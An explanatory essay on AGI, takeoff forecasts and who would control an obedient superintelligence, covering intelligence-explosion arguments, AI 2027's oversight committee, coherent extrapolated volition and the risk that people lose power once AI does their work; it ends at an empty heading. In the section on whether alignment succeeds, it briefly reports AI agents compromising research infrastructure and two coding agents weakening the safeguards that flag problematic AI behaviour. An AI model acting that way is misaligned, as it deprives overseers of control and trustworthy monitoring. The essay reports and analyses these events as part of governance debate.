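# From AGI to Superintelligence: Who Controls It, and Can Power Stay Balanced on the Way?

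## What is meant by AGI, superintelligence and takeoff?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans, or teams of them, at nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period of accelerating progress from AGI to superintelligence. Philosophers, economists, forecasters and AI companies have written about who would hold power during and after takeoff. Many of them set aside the danger that AI systems escape human control. They assume that engineers learn to build systems that reliably follow instructions, and ask what questions would remain.

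### The terms

An AGI could do the job of a tax lawyer or a structural engineer for months, to a standard an employer would accept. But people set very different thresholds for the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires an AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, language models by early 2023 already answered questions with more general knowledge than any living person. Someone who cares mostly about breadth could date AGI from then, while someone who wants a worker that needs no supervision would say it still hasn't arrived.

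Forecasters often replace the term "AGI" with tests of whether an AI could substitute for human workers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses a harder test, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a still higher bar. It is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which puts it at the lower edge of superintelligence. A forecast of "AGI by 2028" could refer to any of these.

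Superintelligence requires breadth as well as strength. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they do not qualify because they only play chess. A system would qualify if it could far outdo the best specialist teams at designing a vaccine, planning a chip factory and preparing a government's position for a trade negotiation.

"Alignment" can mean two things. Intent alignment means that an AI reliably tries to do what its principals want, where principals are the people or bodies whose intentions it serves. A chatbot on a bank's website has at least three: the developer, the bank and the customer. Value alignment means that an AI pursues good ends of its own accord, whoever gives the orders. If a president asks for a plan to postpone an election indefinitely, an intent-aligned system with the president as its principal writes it, while a value-aligned system refuses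 if it judges the plan to be wrong.

The remaining terms come from politics. A balance of power exists when no actor can impose its will on all the others, as among the great powers of Europe after 1815. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival if it chose. The American monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 came close but fell short, since the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union kept tightening its hold on Eastern Europe. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds the power to shape the future, such as a world government with the only superintelligence. It is multipolar if several actors hold that power, as they would if the United States, China and a few companies each ran a superintelligence.

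A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later gain from breaking it. For example, a leading company might offer its rivals a share of its future profits if they stop competing. The rivals have reason to refuse no matter how large the share, because by the time payment is due the company may be too strong for anyone to make it pay. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to change. A mild example is the US Constitution's rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent.

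### How AI speeds up the making of AI

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI. Companies more often use the term "recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

Researchers at an AI company write code, run experiments on training methods and decide what to try next. When an AI system takes over part of this work, the company finds improvements sooner, such as a way to train a model to the same level with less computation. The next model is then more capable or cheaper to run, so the company can put more and better AI systems to work on research and find the next improvement sooner still. None of this requires additional chips, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls it a software feedback loop.

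Anthropic uses a small version of one step as a test. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

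Whether such steps add up to an explosion depends on how much software performance improves as research effort grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that for rapid and sustained progress, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, over many doublings. Better software makes better artificial researchers, so we can count each gain in performance as an equal gain in effort for the next round. If one doubling of effort produces *r* doublings in performance, then with *r* = 0.5 an initial doubling of effort multiplies performance by 1.41, the next round multiplies it by 1.19 and the one after by 1.09, and the total gain never exceeds a factor of 2. With *r* = 1.2, the successive factors are 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3, and they keep growing until the software nears some limit.

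Estimates from several kinds of software generally suggest that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and the paper gives a roughly even chance that the loop would make progress accelerate. The limit also looks distant, since by one rough measure language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, based on the computation a brain performs by adulthood.

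Research labour done by AI would grow quickly even if the loop died out. The March 2025 paper estimated that the efficiency of running models rises about tenfold a year, and that the hardware for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow about 25 times as many copies of a model of a given ability each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

The main doubts concern whatever AI does not speed up. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the slowest remaining part of a process limits the pace of the whole. If AI makes nine tenths of a project instantaneous and people do the last tenth at their old speed, the project runs ten times faster, and improving the AI further on its nine tenths adds nothing. Anthropic has already hit a limit of this kind in human review of code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues,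 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

Research judgement may be another such limit. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path, showed models the work so far, and had a separate Claude model compare each model's proposed next step with the human's. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. So as of that spring, the models had become useful for catching mistakes but were still well short of replacing good judgement.

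How long a takeoff would last depends on how these doubts are resolved. If returns stay high and judgement can be trained like other skills, it could take months. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence follows around a year after software progress begins to feed on itself. If progress has to wait for chip factories, power stations and slow experiments, takeoff could last many years. The difference matters for political institutions, because an eight-month takeoff could begin and end between two elections. But even slower progress could be fast by today's standards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a conservative scenario with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs. Its simple growth model still yields more than three hundred years of technological progress, at current rates, within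 a decade. After allowing for the need for experiments and equipment, the paper considers at least a century's worth in that decade more likely than not.

### Where things stand in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. The rise overstates the gain in ability if they learned which tasks suit an agent, and understates it if they began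 to assign harder ones. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its total research and development Claude carries out. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, introduced the measure, and the company estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI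 involvement to full autonomy. This is a weak check because the company's own models are grading their own contribution. The rise since February may also be partly due to the threshold, because a task adds nothing to the share until Claude leads it, at which point it counts in full.

METR, a group that tests AI models, has tried to estimate the speed of progress, which neither percentage measures. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, since progress also depends on computing power, which more productive staff do not increase. The range is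 wide, and better estimates may be slow to come because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The estimate abruptly changed forecasts. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group's dates hardly changed. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* unanimously forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. It put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of this size by November.

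Their separate methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date comes from keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate, and another method extends the trend in Anthropic's ratings of Claude. If the true value of METR's figure were near 1.3, the case for early 2027 would lose most of its support. Opinion elsewhere is divided. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

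### The assumption that alignment succeeds

Most of the debate about power after AGI assumes that alignment succeeds, usually meaning intent alignment. This assumption is useful because it matters little which company or state built a superintelligence if nobody controls it. Current systems do not yet meet the assumption. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company then suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour.

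Such failures make up a small share of agents' actions but are still numerous. According to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or some twenty thousand actions. Many of those may have been simple mistakes. The feedback loop makes even rare faults more serious because, as Anthropic warns, misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Lifland and colleagues state that companies are "not on track" to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

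Some think that if engineers succeed in aligning a superintelligence, it could then solve every other problem, leaving only the question of whose intent it serves. Others hold that the period before superintelligence is especially dangerous, because people will have to make decisions that are hard to reverse while power shifts too fast to stay balanced. They will have to make some of those decisions before an aligned superintelligence exists to help them.

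## If superintelligence obeys, is the only question whom it obeys?

The view that an aligned superintelligence would leave only one question open rests on a short argument:

Premise 1: The superintelligence does what its principals intend.

Premise 2: It is able enough to solve the technical, economic and institutional problems that remain.

Premise 3: No rival can override it.

Conclusion: How the future goes depends on what the principals want.

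The argument is appealing because it replaces thousands of policy questions with one. If it is right, nobody needs to work out today how to pay for pensions once machines do most jobs, because the superintelligence will find the scheme its principals would like best.

### Do the premises hold?

It is harder than it sounds for a system to do what its principals intend. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A system that gives him box A does what he said but not what he wanted. Fred's case is easy because he would agree that he wanted box B as soon as he looked inside the boxes. But suppose a president tells a superintelligence to make the country secure. She has never considered most of the ways it could do so, so she has no intentions about them. Someone must decide beforehand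 how far the system should go beyond its instructions.

A perfectly obedient system can also disappoint the people it obeys. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), a forum essay by the forecaster Kokotajlo, lists several kinds of misalignment, including two in which the system has exactly the goals its creators gave it. In one, those goals may have disastrous side effects that nobody foresaw, as contracts and constitutions sometimes do. In the other, the creators may be selfish or reckless, and the system may act on those vices in ways they would have regretted had they been better people. If a company's executives and its government give conflicting orders, the system also needs a ranking of whom to obey, and whoever writes that ranking partly decides who controls the system.

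The premise about ability is strongest for technical problems, such as curing a disease. Institutional problems are harder because people disagree about what would count as a solution. Suppose three people must choose between constitutions A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Even a superintelligence can't find the majority's favourite, because there isn't one. It would presumably be good at looking for a fourth constitution that all three like better. If there isn't one, someone has to choose a rule for settling the matter, and different rules favour different people.

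The premise that no rival can override the system assumes that it has a decisive strategic advantage. If several superintelligences served different principals, the outcome would also depend on what each side could get from the others.

Even if all three premises hold, kind principals may not be enough. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital's online AI alignment reference, gives the example of ancient Greeks ordering a superintelligence to provide glorious deaths in battle. Principals today could make a less obvious mistake. They could order health, peace and plenty for everyone on Earth, and permanently rule out anything more ambitious because they had barely considered it. Most people would be delighted. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on the disputed ethical claim that a future with vastly more good lives, spread over many star systems, would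 be vastly better. But someone who rejects that claim could still object to an order that stops later generations from changing their minds. The principals could avoid the mistake by using the superintelligence to explore their options before giving it any final order, but they would have to want to, and political pressure usually favours more familiar goals.

### Can people give power away by writing goals?

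Kokotajlo expects a company to keep the first AGI secret for some months, with only its leaders and a few people from the White House making the important decisions. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build it first, but he now thinks even they would face strong temptations. They might, for example, ask their AIs how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made. He believes this concentration of power is avoidable. He wants companies to publish what their internal systems can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those systems, and let employees criticise their company's safety arguments in public.

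A reader replied under the essay that he could see no such alternative. He argued that whoever sets the goals of an aligned superintelligence holds all the power. Nice developers might make it loyal to humanity, or make it loyal to themselves and then use it for humanity. He considered these more or less the same, since everyone else depends on the developers' kindness either way. He thought asking the public wouldn't work either, because no existing method faithfully combines the preferences of billions of people, and the US government would probably take over any attempt. In his view, that leaves trusting a small group, handing the decision to an erratic process such as an election, or stopping the development of superintelligence. He did concede that a group of idealists and psychopaths might agree on loyalty to humanity as a compromise, because the psychopaths would have to feign concern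 for others to keep the idealists from uniting against them.

Developers exercise power when they choose a superintelligence's goals, but they don't have to keep that power afterwards. Suppose a rich woman puts her fortune into a trust for her town. If she can cancel the trust whenever she likes, the money is still hers in practice. If she can't, she has chosen who benefits but can't later spend the money on herself. Developers could give up power in a similar way by building a superintelligence with goals that it defends against all later changes, including changes they ask for themselves. But then nobody could correct a mistake in the goals. If developers keep the ability to correct the system, they can also use it to take the power back.

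The reply also assumes that someone sets the goals once. Companies now revise their instructions with each new model, so employees, courts and voters have chances to object between models. Kokotajlo's proposals would help them do so by keeping them informed. The proposals would help less if takeoff were so fast that several generations of models appeared before a court could hear a case.

### One person or one government

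A superintelligence that obeys one person avoids deadlock and conflicting orders, but leaves everyone else dependent on that person's character. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, another forum essay, predicts that people with early access will make themselves immortal and more intelligent, then use that advantage to gather more resources. It argues that if several people did so, they would probably fight and the most ruthless would win. A commenter objects that power mostly frees people to do what they already wanted, and that some billionaires, such as Bill Gates, seem sincere about helping others. That may be true of many people, but a bad ruler today still depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and obedient AI could replace them.

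Even an elected government, which looks safer because voters can remove it, would be hard to restrain if its superintelligence obeyed the president. A law limiting what the president may ask of the system would be about as secure as a ban on coups in a country whose soldiers all put the commander's wishes above the law. Judges and legislators would have to enforce it against someone with much more capable help than they have.

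This danger also lasts longer than the danger of misalignment, which should shrink once engineers know how to prevent it. Each new person who controls an obedient superintelligence could abuse it, so a trustworthy first president is not enough. If each had an independent 2% chance of using it to end democracy, the chance that fifty in a row would refrain is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A single failure could be permanent, since a dictator with such a system could prevent any successor from taking over. Early leaders could reduce the risk by adding checks, so the real risk might be far lower than this calculation implies.

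### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a committee might control a superintelligence. In its scenario, a leak reveals that the most advanced AI at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, may be misaligned. The government and the company set up an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. In this version of the story, engineers then align a series of new models. The president merges the leading American AI projects, and the committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and a similar number of government officials, including the president.

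The members adopt rules to restrain one another. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. The AI may not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of its successors. Each member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help in plotting against the rest.

The 2028 presidential election tests these rules. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because someone might otherwise expose them. The contest still isn't equal, because the vice president's administration has also used the AI to negotiate a popular treaty with China. During the campaign, his opponent argues that Congress should control the AI, and he replies that Congress is too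 slow. The vice president, who was far behind in March, wins easily.

*AI 2027* describes this arrangement as unstable. The public would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. Members who favour democracy might then alert Congress, which could do little against a united committee that controlled every AI system but could have real influence over a divided one. Control might pass to Congress and later to the public. But some members might be ambitious, or afraid that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. The AI could offer them a nonviolent, seemingly democratic way to keep power that was almost certain to work. The scenario presents both outcomes as plausible, and suggests the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves by 2028, before outsiders noticed.

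The AI is equally obedient in both endings. The outcome depends on the committee members' wishes, but also on the voting rule, the shared records and the threat of exposure. If approval by the whole committee means unanimity, a single member can block an attempt to seize power by giving the AI new goals, but can also block a reform that would give control to Congress. So "what the principals want" has no definite meaning for a group until someone specifies how the group makes decisions.

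The story is weak evidence about whether such a committee would behave well. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but they call the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation, and consider its technical assumptions optimistic. The reader who disputed Kokotajlo's essay found this ending "incredibly fantastical". A later plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends an international deal and a verified slowdown instead.

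### The law

*AI 2027* argues that if engineers can align an AI to particular people, they can very likely align it to the rule of law. Such an AI would refuse to help with a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, it would follow its best reading of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers.

Requiring a superintelligence to follow the law would block the crudest abuses, but the law has gaps. According to the scenario, a chief executive who ordered an AI to make its successors secretly loyal to him would probably break no existing law. Legislators can close that gap, but they can also pass bad laws, and somebody has to decide which interpretation the system follows when courts disagree. A law-following superintelligence would also sometimes refuse its principals, so the original argument's assumption of obedience no longer fully holds. Firmer refusal makes the system better at resisting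 a would-be dictator but harder for honest officials to correct when it misreads the law. Designers could give it some independence, as constitutional courts have, and still let a large and varied group of institutions correct it together.

### All of humanity

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for making everyone a principal. The system would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed. Fred would get box B, because he would ask for it if he knew more.

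Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. It would leave options open where people's wishes were unpredictable. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which could replace itself if people's improved selves preferred something else.

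Arbital considers the idea much too difficult for a first superintelligence, but recommends it as something rivals could agree on in advance for a later one. The idea is attractive because people can accept a method while disagreeing about the answer, just as two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron can still agree to run an experiment.

But they must first agree on who counts. Arbital proposes all living humans, including small children and isolated tribes, because the group is simple and covers everyone in present politics. It leaves out animals and the dead because the living, if they would want to on reflection, can choose to protect or include them. A commenter lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence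 of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the plan needs.

The method of combining wishes can go badly wrong as well. Suppose representatives of everyone bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose also that 99% of people would create a good future, worth 1 to an ordinary person, while 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would rather get nothing than face the lottery, so the 1% could demand the whole future. A 2023 note in the Arbital entry credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and treats it as sufficient reason not to use such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

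The programmers would keep some power too. Yudkowsky says that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but admits that they choose the starting point. If they look at the result before acting on it, they may be tempted to overrule it, as the ancient Greeks would have been if it included no glorious deaths. If they don't look, they may miss a fatal error. Arbital also considers that most of humanity might, even on reflection, accept the enslavement of artificial minds. It suggests checking the result against the predicted wishes of the project's contributors. If they would reject it, the system would try again, leaving out people predicted to ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the system would shut down. This precaution is sensible, but it gives the machine's builders a veto.

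The proposal also doesn't explain why the people in control would build it this way. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* asks whether they would choose such a sensible design over their own interests. A commenter replies that building a system to serve one person is about as hard as building one to serve humanity, since either system must interpret people as they would wish. If so, politics will decide which one gets built.

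### Could people hold such a system to account?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political accountability depends on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. Central banks, for example, publish minutes, their governors answer questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint new governors. If the minutes are vague, the other two still provide a check. But all three require overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves, so they would all fail together if an AI governed in ways that no overseer could evaluate.

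Better engineering might resolve some of the difficulty. Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. For example, an American company kept secret how its software predicted whether offenders would reoffend, but an expert who saw the method could have understood it. A superintelligence's reasoning might be impossible for anyone to follow. Rost also draws on the republican idea that a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind, because the master could interfere at any time. He concludes that better institutions could perhaps limit such a system's remit and reduce dependence on a single machine, but that legitimacy and freedom from domination would need new political theory.

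One objection is that the test assumes its result, because it applies standards designed for humans to a system defined as beyond human understanding. Rost answers that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. That shows the standards are useful for ordinary cases, but not that a superintelligence could have passed. The more useful finding is that separate safeguards can depend on the same human ability and so fail together.

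Rost's case concerns an AI with its own governing authority, though he assumes that it at least tries to fulfil its mandate. Obedience to human principals would reduce the problem but not remove it. In *AI 2027*, an AI sorts the government's options towards China into three strategies, and the president picks one. An intent-aligned adviser would try to give him the list he would want. But he could not tell whether it had missed a fourth strategy, and voters would find it even harder to judge his choice. Weaker AI systems that people understand better could check some of the advice, so some accountability could remain.

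### An answer or a restatement?

The argument restates the question of who should have power and benefit from it. If its premises hold, whom a superintelligence obeys matters enormously, but the argument gives no reason to choose a president over a parliament, or the living over future generations. More intelligence could help people predict what each choice would lead to, and might reveal compromises that nobody had thought of, but choosing would still require some standard for weighing one person's claims against another's.

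The outcome depends on how a superintelligence's principals make decisions, as well as on who they are. Two equally obedient superintelligences could serve the same twenty people and produce very different futures if a bare majority could change one system's goals but changing the other's required unanimity.

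## Would abundance settle who gets what?

If superintelligence multiplied the world's output thousands of times, it might hardly seem to matter whom it obeyed, because a tiny share of the proceeds would make everyone rich. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes this case cheerfully in his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything. Even if they do, he argues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst outcome for a reader would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

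Some people who worry about inequality after AGI accept much of this. Rudolf (2024), in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, imagines American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 70,000-fold, before that 1% came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take eight years if it doubled every six months, but about 375 years at 3% annual growth, so the optimistic case needs explosive growth as well as generosity. The generosity is uncertain too. One reader of the essay objects that concern for distant strangers depends on culture, which superintelligence would probably change unpredictably.

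### Comfort, position and a say

Abundance supplies only one of the three things people may want from a share of output: material comfort, such as good food, medicine and free time. People may also care about their position relative to others, which determines who gets the house on the best beach. And they may want a say in what happens to their town, their country or humanity as a whole.

In an invented example, output grows 200-fold while the share going to the poorer half of the population falls from 8% to 0.1%. That half would still receive 2.5 times as much as before.

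| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 20,000 |
| Poorer half's share | 8% | 0.1% |
| Poorer half's income | 8 | 20 |
| Richer half's income | 92 | 19,980 |
| Richer half's income as a multiple of the poorer half's | 11.5 | 999 |

The poorer half's income rises 2.5 times. It would have become poorer in absolute terms only if its share of total income had fallen below 0.04%. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, a common simplification in economics, then everyone is better off, but the richer half's well-being rises nearly six times as much.

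But the poorer half's share of the market has fallen from 8% to 0.1%, so a company loses much less by ignoring them. They also fare badly when competing for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. If the price of land rose as fast as output, their income would buy only an eightieth as much of it as before.

People could struggle to meet basic needs even in a rich economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this absolute disempowerment and distinguishes it from relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while housing became unaffordable. People who owned a home, or had a legal right to one, would be much safer than people who had only a cash income.

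Relative position might matter less to the very rich than it does today. A commenter on Rudolf's essay points out that anyone could do little with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Others reply that money may buy a longer life, or more intelligence and energy. If so, differences in wealth would become differences in ability, and the people who started out ahead would become better at staying ahead.

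### Would anyone still own anything?

Rudolf's essay argues that money is hard to turn into results today because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often committed to their own goals. Once AI can do their work, anyone with enough computing power can run copies of the best researcher. Money then buys results more easily, while most people lose the work that gave them income and bargaining power. Clever newcomers can no longer beat rich incumbents, so the ranking of people by wealth at that moment could become permanent. In Rudolf's best case, the world resembles a much richer, more unequal and very static Norway, with its wealth coming from AI instead of oil. In a worse case, it has a hereditary aristocracy descended from people who owned the right assets at the right time.

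The most radical reply is that superintelligence would soon follow AGI and make ownership irrelevant. One commenter on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* writes that human capital would then be worth as much as "ant capital or bear capital". Another asks why a superintelligence would need an economy, and expects the first superintelligence to take control before a second appears. Rudolf concedes that a single system planning all production would break his argument, but he doubts that this is exactly what will happen. Resources would still be finite, and if several parties wanted different things, they would have reasons to trade.

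So the dispute is largely about whether the outcome is unipolar or multipolar. In a unipolar outcome, whoever controls the superintelligence decides what shares are worth. Ownership might then be irrelevant, but distribution would still matter, because the controllers would decide who gets each galaxy instead of markets.

Property rights also need someone to enforce them. *On owning galaxies*, a forum essay, describes them as entries in government databases that last only as long as someone with enough power defends them. It doubts that a chief executive who had aligned a superintelligence to himself would step down because his board had the legal right to remove him. Alexander replies that property could survive if companies succeed with their current approach to alignment, which is to write a specification that tells a model to serve its users and obey national law, among other things.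 Anyone who wanted to replace this with personal loyalty would have to get past the alignment staff, the shareholders and the government. Takeoff would also leave little time for a revolution, and many of the people in charge would be rich and content with the existing order.

Existing claims therefore survive only if AI systems follow the law, nobody who can override it wants to, and lawmakers leave the claims alone. Courts might still settle disputes, but AI systems would increasingly enforce their rulings, so owners would depend on whoever those systems obeyed. One commenter objects that even if a chief executive could not turn an AI against his own company, the company as a whole might turn it against everyone else. Value alignment would be no safer for owners because, as *On owning galaxies* points out, an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution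 of wealth that existed when it was built.

Lawmakers might also redistribute wealth. Replying to Rudolf in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, Alexander considers it fairly likely that governments will keep control and tax the largest fortunes. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may be less tolerant once those billionaires are immortal and no longer work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell argues that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work.

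Taxing capital would become harder in another respect, because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. A country that taxed capital heavily alone could quickly become economically insignificant, so governments would have to coordinate. A country that refused might soon outgrow the rest.

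### Why institutions have looked after people

Rudolf has since complained that readers focused on savings and inequality between people. His main concern was that states and companies would lose their reasons to care about people at all. Kulveit and colleagues develop this idea in detail. They argue that people influence institutions explicitly, by acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because institutions can't function without them. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly have to offer what people want. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

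AI could remove these needs one at a time. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble oil-funded states, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. With obedient AI in its army, it wouldn't need willing soldiers either. If the state responded by paying everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues point out, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Rudolf concludes that people would be relying on the state's benevolence and should lock it in while they still have leverage. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people.

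This can happen even if every AI obeys. In a hypothetical town, the owners of three delivery companies each tell an AI to maximise profit. The company that makes human managers review every decision is slower, so it loses customers and closes. The town council now gets most of its revenue from a data centre, and its AI correctly advises that keeping the data centre matters more than keeping the bus service. Each AI has done what the people it works for wanted, but the townspeople have lost their influence, which nobody intended. Reliable obedience may speed this up, since owners and officials will replace people sooner if they can trust the replacement.

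Intent alignment would also help the townspeople defend themselves better. If they had capable AI advisers of their own, these could warn them early, draft laws and help them organise while their votes and work still counted. A great deal therefore depends on whether ordinary people have powerful AI systems that act on their instructions. A single superintelligence could end the competition that drives the process if it served everyone, but if it served a small group, everyone else would lose their influence immediately.

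The historical evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, observe that practically every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. Support for the elderly is a weak comparison, because most workers expect to grow old, while the owners of robots would not expect to end up without them. Support for people who have never been able to work is a better comparison, but the states that provide it still need most of their citizens, so it can't show what a state would do if it needed none of them.

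The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also requires time and continued technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that this progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment, for instance, could bring to power a government that restricts automation. If takeoff lasted only a few months, a superintelligence might arrive before companies and ministries had replaced most of their staff.

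### Income or ownership

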